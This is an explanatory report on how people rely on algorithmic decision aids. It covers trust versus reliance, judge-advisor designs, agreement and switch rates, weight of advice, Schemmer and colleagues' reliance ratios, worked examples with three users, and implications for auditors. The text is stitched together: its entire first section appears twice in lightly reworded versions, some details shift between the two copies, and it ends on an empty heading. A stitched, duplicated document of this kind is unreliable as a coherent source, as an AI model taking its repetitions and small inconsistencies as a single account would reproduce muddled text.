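# What Shapes People's Reliance on Algorithmic Decisions, and What It Means for Auditing

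## What does it mean to rely on an algorithm, and when is reliance appropriate?

An algorithmic decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, an estimate or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. It can range from a simple scoring formula to a language model. Judges see risk scores for defendants, doctors see automated readings of scans, and auditors, who check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture, see transactions that a program has marked as unusual. Because the person makes the decision, the aid's value depends partly on how they use it. People sometimes ignore good advice or accept bad advice, and many experiments have examined when and why.

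Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, put 200 people in this position. Each participant read hotel reviews and decided whether a real guest had written them or a paid online worker had made them up. Suppose a participant answers "genuine", and the screen then shows that the AI predicts the review is fake. The participant can keep the first answer or change it, and earns 12 cents if the final answer is right. The advice comes from a text classifier that is 86% accurate, but the participant does not know this, or that the researchers chose the sixteen reviews so that the advice would be wrong on half of them.

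Reliance is observable behaviour, in this case what the participant does next. A person relies on an aid when they let its advice determine or shift their decision. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Applying these last three terms requires knowing the right answer. The researchers knew it because they knew where each review came from, but an auditor often never finds out.

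Adoption, as distinct from reliance, is the choice by a person or an organisation to start or keep using an aid. In the hotel experiment, the researchers had made that choice for everyone. Outside the laboratory, either can occur without the other. An audit firm can buy a tool whose output its staff then overrule, and judges can rely on risk scores that a court supplies but that they would never have asked for.

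Similar terms appeared earlier in research on automation in cockpits and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) applies the first two terms to advice: accepting incorrect advice is misuse, and rejecting correct advice is disuse. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other information, is one cause of misuse.

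Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for the same reason. Both terms apply whether or not the advice is correct. Someone who rejects correct advice because they are confident in their own answer is under-relying, but they are not averse to algorithms if they would have rejected the same advice from a colleague.

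### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Researchers long treated trust and reliance as nearly the same thing, and some still call reliance a "behavioural" measure of trust. Trust is usually defined, following Lee and See (2004), as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one is vulnerable. Researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. Eckhardt and colleagues use COMPAS, a system that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, to show that someone can rely on a system without trusting it. A judge might distrust COMPAS after a bad experience with it and still base a sentence on its score, for lack of an alternative or to hand over some of the responsibility. People can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice because they think it is mistaken.

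The hotel experiment shows the same separation between trust and reliance. Half the participants saw only the advice, and the other half also saw an explanation of why the system gave it, with the words in the review that had counted most highlighted. Trust on a seven-point scale was nearly the same, at 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. But when participants had started out wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 38.9% of cases with explanations, compared with 29.6% without. That difference is at the conventional threshold of significance (p = 0.05), so it should be treated with caution, but a trust questionnaire would have missed it.

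Trust is still related to reliance, but only loosely. In the same experiment, participants who trusted the aid more were more likely to switch to right advice and less likely to hold out against wrong advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. The kind of trust measured also matters. In an experiment reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people discussed a decision with a conversational AI and then decided again. Of several dimensions of trust, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance.

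Interviews suggest why trust and reliance can differ. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, and trusted human experts more, but still turned to AI because asking an expert has social drawbacks that asking a machine does not. Choosing whom to consult is closer to adoption than to reliance on a given piece of advice, but the example still shows that people's attitudes can differ from their behaviour. Because time pressure and low self-confidence can also lead people to rely on AI they do not trust, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concludes that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative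 AI, notes that a high or low score on a well-validated trust scale cannot establish good judgment, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

### First estimate, advice, final decision

To observe reliance, an experimenter has to know what the person would have done without the advice. The standard solution is the judge-advisor system, which comes from psychological research on advice between people. The "judge" makes the decision, and the "advisor", which can be a person or an algorithm, supplies the advice. The judge gives a first answer alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. The experimenter can attribute any change between the two answers to the advice with some confidence.

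The advice can also be a conversation instead of a single line. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered thirty reasoning questions, discussed five of them for up to five minutes each with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and then answered those five again.

The alternative is a one-step design, which shows the task and the advice together and records only a final decision. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer it partly because it is closer to ordinary work, where few professionals write down their own judgment before they open the software. The two-step design also changes the behaviour it measures. People who commit to an answer first have thought about the case, which may protect them against bad advice, but they may also cling to that answer when the advice is good. Schemmer and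 colleagues concede that this anchoring could explain why their participants switched so rarely, and they describe their measurement as an approximation of real behaviour.

The one-step design makes agreement hard to interpret. If the advice was "fake" and the person decides "fake", the advice may have persuaded them, or they may have already thought so.

### Counting reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. It works in either design. The switch rate needs a first answer: it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes over to the aid's answer. Both suit decisions with a fixed set of options. For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between the two:

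weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. It is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. If an auditor first estimates a client's unpaid bills at 100, an aid suggests 140, and the auditor settles on 130, the weight is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), it is the only common measure that extends to numerical estimates. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It also doesn't measure whether the advice improved the estimate. In this example, the weight is 0.75 whether the true figure is 140, in which case the auditor's error fell from 40 to 10, or 110, in which case it rose from 10 to 20.

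Agreement and switch rates don't show whether people accept the right recommendations and override the wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with an aid that makes ten yes/no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person who accepts seven of the ten. If the person accepts the seven right ones and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are correct. If the person instead accepts all three wrong ones and four right ones, and overrides the other three right ones, only four decisions are correct. A 70% agreement rate is therefore compatible with as few as four correct decisions or as many as ten.

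Schemmer and colleagues therefore split reliance in two, using only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ. Their first ratio, relative AI reliance, captures correct switches to right advice:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

The second, relative self-reliance, captures correct refusals of wrong advice:

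relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who scored 1 on both would take all the advice that helps and refuse all the advice that harms. One minus the first ratio is the rate of under-reliance among these cases, and one minus the second is the rate of over-reliance.

An example with 100 yes/no cases shows what the different measures capture. The person's first answer and the aid's advice are both right in 50 cases. Only the person is right in 10, only the aid is right in 30, and neither is right in 10. Working alone, the person would get 60 right and the aid 80. They disagree in 40 cases. Three users start from these same first answers and keep them whenever the aid agrees. User A switches in 24 of the 30 cases where only the aid is right and in 6 of the 10 where only the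 aid is wrong. User B accepts all advice. User C switches in 27 of the 30 and in 2 of the 10.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 30) | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 100% | 89% |
| Switch rate | 75% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
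| Right final decisions (of 100) | 78 | 80 | 85 |

A and C have nearly the same agreement rate and switch rate, with A switching 30 times and C 29 times. But A ends with 50 + 24 + 4 = 78 right decisions and C with 50 + 27 + 8 = 85, so only C beats the aid's own 80. The difference is clearest in the cases where they overruled the aid, since A was right in four of ten and C in eight of eleven.

C has reached complementary performance, a joint result better than either the person or the aid achieves alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person using the aid beats the aid alone when relative self-reliance times the number of cases where only the person is right exceeds (one minus relative AI reliance) times the number where only the aid is right. For C that is 0.8 × 10 = 8 against 0.1 × 30 = 3, a net gain of five cases over the aid. For A it is 4 against 6, a net loss of two. The condition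 becomes harder to meet as the aid improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to wrongly override. Results like C's are uncommon in practice. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

### What the measures leave out

Final accuracy can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in a one-step experiment whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw explanations and the separate assessments the system had made from the photographs and from the technical details. Accuracy, which the study uses as its measure of appropriate reliance, was 61.8% with the barest display and 66.9% with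 the fullest. People with the fullest display accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Because the advice was mostly right, agreeing with it more often raised their accuracy, and agreeing every time would have raised it to 75%.

The switch rate can be just as misleading. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues set up, participants who never learned the correct answers switched to an always-wrong assistant's answer 48% of the time and to an always-right assistant's answer 38% of the time. These rates are broadly similar, even though switching led to a wrong answer in the first case and a right answer in the second. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the rates were 21% and 67%, respectively.

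The two ratios avoid these problems by counting only disagreements, which in the worked example means discarding 60 of the 100 cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), whose participants used an aid to tell colds from influenza and dengue fever, gives a sound reason for this. When the first diagnosis and the advice match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or just held the same opinion. But the discarded cases include the ten in which person and aid are both wrong. The advice changes no answer in those cases, but it may still do harm by confirming a mistake that the person would otherwise have gone back to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. For an auditor who already believes that an account is clean, an aid that agrees may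 be the most dangerous kind, and both ratios leave such cases out.

The ratios also rest on few observations. Each participant in the hotel experiment saw sixteen reviews, half with wrong advice, and people were right a little over half the time on their own, so each ratio drew on roughly four cases per person. That is enough to compare groups but far too few to grade an individual. All these counts also weigh errors equally, so clearing a fraudulent entry counts the same as querying an honest one, though hardly anybody would call them equally bad.

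Some decisions have no fixed right answer, such as those involving the moral and personal advice that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* covers. For these, we can still compute agreement, switching and the weight of advice, but we can't compute over-reliance, under-reliance or either ratio without a standard of correctness.

### Three views of "appropriate"

With so many measures available, studies often mean different things by "appropriate reliance". *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies that measured it through behaviour and found three competing views. Ten studies take the "traditional" view, which compares a person's final decision with the advice and the truth, without considering the person's first answer. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two take a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's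 influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

The over-reliance rate depends on which view is used. User C switched to wrong advice in 2 of 10 disagreements, so C's over-reliance is 20% under Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The traditional view also counts the ten cases in which C and the aid were wrong together. C then ends up with the aid's wrong answer in 12 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong, and over-reliance becomes 60%. The dominance view also counts these shared errors, but separately, as "detrimental reliance". It calls switching from a wrong answer to right advice "beneficial over-reliance", which is a contradiction under the definitions used here. Comparing over-reliance rates across studies without checking the definition is therefore a mistake.

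Raees and Papangelis also counted how often the interventions and conditions in these studies improved appropriate reliance. They improved it in 7 studies, worsened it in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. The helpful group includes second opinions and procedures that make people think before they accept advice. The harmful group includes harder tasks and a poor first impression of the system, which are conditions rather than proposed remedies. The tally suggests that no remedy works reliably, but it doesn't measure the size of the effects, and it combines outcomes that the studies measured in different ways.

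For auditing, the more serious limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices. They were mostly online crowd workers, and many had no expertise in the task or stake in it. Seven studies used simulated advice instead of a working system. The measures can be applied to professionals without difficulty, but it is an open question whether professionals over-rely and under-rely at the same rates.

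### Is it a mistake to accept everything from a better aid?

A definition of appropriate reliance that faults every acceptance of wrong advice arguably judges people by hindsight. User B accepted all the advice, including 20 wrong recommendations, and still finished ahead of User A, who tried to be selective. If the aid is right more often than the person, and the person cannot tell its good advice from its bad, then accepting all of it is the best available policy. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier argument from automation research that always relying on a machine is appropriate when the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 50%.

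Whether the objection holds depends on the kind of errors the aid makes. If the errors are random, so that nothing about a case signals that the aid is wrong, the objection is correct. Schemmer and colleagues accept that a person should then always follow the aid if it is better on average and never if it is worse. Other errors are systematic. A classifier may misread sarcasm, or a fraud model may fail on a kind of contract that was absent from its training data, and a person who recognises the pattern can do what C did. In such cases, B's policy limits the joint result to 80 when 85 or more is possible. It also makes the person redundant, which is awkward where the law or a profession requires human oversight.

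Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, take the objection further and propose a different definition. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person follows the aid, and the appropriate level as the one a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. Over-reliance then means following the aid more often than that decision-maker would. This makes over-reliance a property of a person's policy for using the aid, so accepting wrong advice once is not in itself over-reliance.

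Their framework splits any shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Suppose that in the worked example the details of each case are enough to tell which of the 40 disagreements the aid gets wrong. A rational decision-maker would switch in exactly 30 of them, a reliance level of 75%, and end with 90 right. User A also switched 30 times, but in some of the wrong cases, so A's entire shortfall of 12 is discrimination loss. B's shortfall of 10 is all reliance loss. C falls short by 5, of which 1 comes from switching once too seldom and 4 from poor discrimination. If the details are uninformative, the best possible score drops to 80, the appropriate reliance level becomes 100%, and B has no shortfall.

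The distinction also matters for published results. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an aid about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the aid. The re-analysis found that people did side with the aid more often than a rational decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, again on fake hotel reviews, the aid was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from considering their judgments as well, so complementary performance was close to unattainable. These estimates depend on how well one can work out what the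 rational decision-maker would have known. The main analysis uses an upper limit for the rational decision-maker's score, though a more conservative method led to the same conclusions.

This report keeps the case-by-case definitions because nearly all the experiments use them. It uses "over-reliance" to describe what happened, without assuming it was a fault.

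## What does it mean to rely on an algorithm, and when is reliance appropriate?

An algorithmic decision aid is a system that gives a person a prediction, estimate or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. It can be a simple scoring formula or a complex language model. Judges see risk scores for defendants, doctors see automated readings of scans, and auditors, who check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture, see lists of transactions that a program has marked as unusual. The value of the aid therefore depends partly on how the person uses it. People sometimes ignore good advice and sometimes accept bad advice, and researchers have run many experiments to find out when and why.

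In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge whether each of sixteen hotel reviews was written by a real guest or made up by a paid online worker. After a participant answered, the screen showed the AI's prediction. The participant could then keep or change the answer, and earned 12 cents if the final answer was right. The predictions came from a text classifier with an accuracy of 86%. Participants did not know that figure, or that the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI would be wrong on half of them.

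Reliance is observable behaviour. A participant relies on the aid when its advice determines or shifts their decision. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Reliance can be observed without knowing the right answer, but identifying it as appropriate, over-reliance or under-reliance requires that knowledge. The researchers had it because they knew where each review came from, whereas an auditor often never learns the right answer.

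Adoption, by contrast, is the choice by a person or an organisation to start or keep using an aid. In the hotel experiment, the researchers had made that choice for everyone. Outside the laboratory, adoption and reliance don't always go together. An audit firm can buy a tool whose output its staff then overrule, and judges can rely on risk scores that their court supplies but that they would never have asked for.

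Earlier research on automation in cockpits and factories used related terms. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They added "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) applies the first two terms to advice, calling it misuse to accept incorrect advice and disuse to reject correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other information, can lead to misuse.

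Two further terms describe how people respond to the source of advice, regardless of its quality. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for that reason. Someone who rejects correct advice because they are confident in their own answer is under-relying, but they are not showing algorithm aversion if they would have rejected the same advice from a colleague.

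### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

Many studies have treated trust and reliance as interchangeable. Trust is usually defined, following Lee and See (2004), as an attitude, the belief that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. Eckhardt and colleagues show how trust and reliance can differ using the example of COMPAS, a system that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. A judge might distrust COMPAS after a bad experience with it but still base a sentence on its score, either for lack of an alternative or to hand over some of the responsibility. Conversely, someone can trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice as mistaken.

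The hotel experiment shows the same separation between trust and reliance. Half the participants saw only the advice. The other half also saw an explanation of why the system gave that advice, with the words that had counted most highlighted in the review. Trust on a seven-point scale was almost the same without explanations (4.45) as with them (4.40). But when participants started out wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 38.9% of cases with explanations, compared with 29.6% without. A trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference, though the evidence for it is tentative because it sits exactly at the conventional threshold of significance (p = 0.05).

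Trust still matters. In the same experiment, participants who trusted the aid more were more likely to switch to right advice and less likely to hold out against wrong advice. But the link between trust and reliance is loose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust scale correlated at 0.425 with how often people followed the advice, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation. The kind of trust also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people discussed a decision with a conversational AI and then decided again. Of several dimensions of trust, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance.

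Interviews suggest why trust and reliance can differ. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, and trusted human experts more, but turned to AI anyway because of social barriers to consulting the experts. Although choosing whom to consult is closer to adoption than to reliance on a given piece of advice, the interviews still show that people's attitudes may not match their behavior. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do with advice, which is why Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether the system deserved it. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent use of generative AI, notes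 that a high or low score on a well-validated trust scale cannot establish good judgment, which depends on whether trust changes with evidence about the system's performance.

### First estimate, advice, final decision

To observe reliance, an experimenter has to know what the person would have done without the advice. The standard method is the judge-advisor system, which comes from psychological research on advice between people. The "judge" makes the decision, and the "advisor", which can be a person or an algorithm, supplies the advice. The judge answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The experimenter can attribute any change between the two answers to the advice with some confidence.

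*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) adapted this format by replacing the line of advice with a conversation. People answered thirty reasoning questions, discussed five of them for up to five minutes each with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and then answered those five again.

The alternative is a one-step design, which presents the task and the advice together and records only a final decision. This looks more like ordinary work, where few professionals write down an independent judgment before they open the software, and Schoeffer and colleagues prefer it partly for that reason. The two-step design also changes the behaviour it measures. People who commit to an answer first have thought about the case, which may protect them against bad advice, but they may also cling to that answer when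 the advice is good. Schemmer and colleagues concede that this anchoring could explain why their participants switched so seldom, and they describe their measurement as an approximation of real behaviour.

The one-step design makes agreement hard to interpret. If the advice was "fake" and the person decides "fake", the advice may have persuaded them, or they may already have thought so.

### Counting reliance

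The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. It works in either design. The switch rate needs a first answer: it is the share of initial disagreements in which the person goes over to the aid's answer. Both suit decisions with a fixed set of options. For numerical estimates researchers use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

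weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an auditor first estimates a client's unpaid bills at 100, an aid suggests 140, and the auditor settles on 130. The weight of advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75, where 0 means the auditor ignored the advice and 1 means the auditor adopted it completely. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), it is the only common measure that extends to numerical estimates. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It also doesn't show whether following the advice improved the estimate. The weight is 0.75 whether the true figure is 140, in which case moving to 130 cut the auditor's error from 40 to 10, or 110, in which case the same move doubled the error from 10 to 20.

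Agreement and switch rates also don't distinguish accepting right recommendations from accepting wrong ones. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an aid makes ten yes/no recommendations, seven of them right, and a person accepts seven of the ten. If the person accepts the seven right ones and overrides the other three, all ten final decisions are correct. If the person instead accepts all three wrong ones and four right ones, and overrides the remaining three right ones, only four decisions are correct. An agreement rate of 70% can therefore result in as few as four correct decisions or as many as ten.

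Schemmer and colleagues therefore split reliance in two, using only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ. Their first ratio, relative AI reliance, captures correct switches to right advice:

relative AI reliance = (first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right) / (first answer wrong, advice right)

The second, relative self-reliance, captures correct refusals of wrong advice:

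relative self-reliance = (first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right) / (first answer right, advice wrong)

Each term in brackets is a number of cases. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who scores 1 on both takes all helpful advice and refuses all harmful advice. One minus relative AI reliance is the rate of under-reliance among these cases, and one minus relative self-reliance is the rate of over-reliance.

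An example with 100 yes/no cases shows what the different metrics measure. In 50 cases, the person's first answer and the aid's advice are both right. In 10 only the person is right, in 30 only the aid is right, and in 10 neither is. Working alone, the person would get 60 right and the aid 80. They disagree in 40 cases. Suppose three users all start with these first answers and keep their answer whenever the aid agrees with it. User A switches in 24 of the 30 cases where only the aid is right, and in 6 of the 10 where only the person is right. User B accepts all advice. User C switches in 27 of the 30 and in 2 of the 10.

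| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (of 30) | 24 | 30 | 27 |
| Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 100% | 89% |
| Switch rate | 75% | 100% | 72.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Right final decisions (of 100) | 78 | 80 | 85 |

A and C have nearly the same agreement and switch rates, since A switched 30 times and C 29 times. But A made 50 + 24 + 4 = 78 right decisions and C made 50 + 27 + 8 = 85, so only C did better than the aid, which was right 80 times. The difference is clearest in the cases where they overruled the aid, where A was right in four of ten and C in eight of eleven.

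C has reached what the literature calls complementary performance, a joint result better than either the person or the aid achieves alone. According to Schemmer and colleagues, the joint result beats the aid when the number of cases where only the person is right, multiplied by relative self-reliance, exceeds the number where only the aid is right, multiplied by one minus relative AI reliance. For C that is 0.8 × 10 = 8 against 0.1 × 30 = 3, so C gets five more cases right than the aid alone. For A it is 4 against 6, so A gets two fewer. The condition also shows that beating the aid gets harder as the aid improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to wrongly reject.

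### What the measures leave out

Final accuracy can rise simply because people agree more often with an aid that is usually right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in a one-step experiment whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right in 75% of cases. Some participants saw only the overall advice. Others also saw explanations and the system's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. Accuracy, which the study uses as its measure of appropriate reliance, was 61.8% with the simplest display and 66.9% with the fullest. The researchers also found that people with the fullest display accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but caught wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). They agreed more whether the advice was right or wrong, and this raised their accuracy because the aid was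 mostly right. Agreeing every time would have raised it to 75%. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite, people working with AI also did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

The switch rate can be just as misleading. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who never learned the correct answers switched to the assistant's answer 48% of the time when it was always wrong and 38% of the time when it was always right. These rates are broadly similar, but switching led to wrong answers in the first case and right answers in the second. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the rates were 21% and 67%.

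The two ratios avoid these problems by using only disagreements, which in the worked example means discarding 60 of the 100 cases. This is partly justified. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), whose participants used an aid to tell colds from influenza and dengue fever, points out that when the first diagnosis and the advice match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the aid or just held the same opinion. But the discarded cases include the ten in which person and aid are both wrong. In those cases the advice changes no answer, but it may still do harm by confirming a mistake that the person would otherwise have gone back to check. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. For an auditor who already believes that an account is clean, advice that agrees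 may be the most dangerous kind, and neither ratio would measure its effect.

The ratios also rest on few observations. In the hotel experiment, each participant saw sixteen reviews, half with wrong advice, and people were right a little over half the time on their own, so each ratio drew on roughly four cases per person. That is enough to compare groups but far too few to grade an individual. All these counts also weigh errors equally, so clearing a fraudulent entry counts the same as querying an honest one, though hardly anyone would call them equally bad.

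Some decisions have no single right answer, such as the personal and moral choices that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* deals with. One can still compute agreement, switching and the weight of advice for these decisions, but computing over-reliance, under-reliance and both ratios requires a standard of correctness.

### Three views of "appropriate"

With so many measures available, studies often mean different things by "appropriate reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experimental studies that measured it through behaviour and found three competing views. Ten studies take the review's "traditional" view, which compares the person's final decision with the advice and the truth but ignores the person's first answer. Another ten follow Schemmer and colleagues. The remaining two take a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's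 influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental.

The measured rate of over-reliance depends on which view is used. User C switched to wrong advice in only 2 of 10 disagreements, so C's over-reliance is 20% on the ratios above. The traditional view also counts the ten cases in which C and the aid gave the same wrong answer, which raises over-reliance to 60% (12 of the 20 cases where the advice was wrong). The dominance view includes those shared errors too, but labels them separately as "detrimental reliance". It calls switching from a wrong answer to right advice "beneficial over-reliance", which is a contradiction in terms on the more common definitions. Comparing over-reliance rates across studies without checking the definition is therefore a mistake.

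Raees and Papangelis also tallied how the interventions in these studies affected appropriate reliance. Interventions helped in 7 studies, hurt in 5 and had no explicit effect in 6. The helpful group includes second opinions and procedures that make people think before they accept advice. The harmful group includes harder tasks and a poor first impression of the system, which aren't remedies. The tally doesn't show how large the effects were, and it combines outcomes that the studies measured in different ways, so it supports little more than the conclusion that no remedy works reliably.

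For auditing, the more serious limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were novices, mostly online crowd workers. In nearly half of the studies, the task had no connection to the participants' expertise. Seven studies used simulated advice instead of a working system. The same measures can easily be used with professionals, but it is unclear whether professionals would over-rely and under-rely at the same rates.

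### Is it a mistake to accept everything from a better aid?

One objection to a definition that faults every acceptance of wrong advice is that it judges people by hindsight. User B accepted all the advice, including 20 wrong recommendations, and still finished ahead of A, who tried to be selective. If the aid is right more often than the person, and the person cannot tell its good advice from its bad, the best available policy is to accept all of it. Schemmer and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2008), who argue that always relying on automation is appropriate when it is right 99% of the time and a person is right 50% of the time.

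Whether the objection holds depends on the kind of errors the aid makes. Some errors are random, meaning that nothing about the case signals that the aid is wrong. The objection is correct for these errors, and Schemmer and colleagues agree that one should then always follow the aid if it is better on average and never if it is worse. Other errors are systematic. A classifier may fail on sarcasm, or a fraud model on a kind of contract that was absent from its training data, and a person who recognises the pattern can do what C did. B's policy then caps the joint result at 80 when 85 or more is possible. It also makes the person redundant, which is a problem where the law or a profession has assigned a person to oversee the aid.

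Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) take the objection further in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and propose a different definition. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person sides with the aid, and the appropriate level as the one a perfectly rational decision-maker would choose with the same information. Over-reliance then means siding with the aid more often than that decision-maker would. This describes a person's policy across cases, so a single acceptance of wrong advice no longer proves over-reliance. Most experiments still count over-reliance case by case, and those counts show that a person accepted wrong advice but not whether the person was at fault.

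The framework splits any shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from siding with the aid too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. Suppose that in the worked example the details of each case show which of the 40 disagreements the aid gets wrong. A rational decision-maker would switch in exactly 30 of them, a reliance level of 75%, and end with 90 right. User A also has a reliance level of 75%, so A's entire shortfall of 12 is discrimination loss. B's shortfall of 10 is all reliance loss. C falls short by 5, of which 1 comes from switching once too seldom and 4 from poor discrimination. If the details don't help identify the aid's errors, the best score anyone can expect drops to 80 and the appropriate reliance level becomes 100%. B's reliance level is already 100%, so B would have no shortfall.

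The split can overturn a diagnosis when applied to real data. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an aid about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the aid. The re-analysis found that people did side with the aid more often than a rational decision-maker would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), again on fake hotel reviews, the aid was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting them, so complementary performance was hardly attainable. These estimates depend on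 how well researchers can work out what the rational decision-maker would have known. The main analysis uses an upper limit for that ideal score, though a more conservative method led to the same conclusions. For the law school questions, Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise where the aid is likely to fail, rather than raise or lower their overall trust in it.

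## Which factors do systematic reviews identify, and how solid are their lists?

In a systematic review, researchers choose search terms, databases and rules for which studies to keep, publish these so that others can repeat the search, and then classify what they found. A meta-analysis also converts the results of comparable studies into a common unit, the effect size, and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Meta-analyses exist for some narrow questions, such as whether people prefer human or algorithmic advice. Three broader reviews of what makes people accept or reject an algorithmic aid classify the evidence without pooling it. Such reviews can show which factors researchers have studied and which way the results pointed, but not how much each factor matters.

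### Three reviews, three classifications

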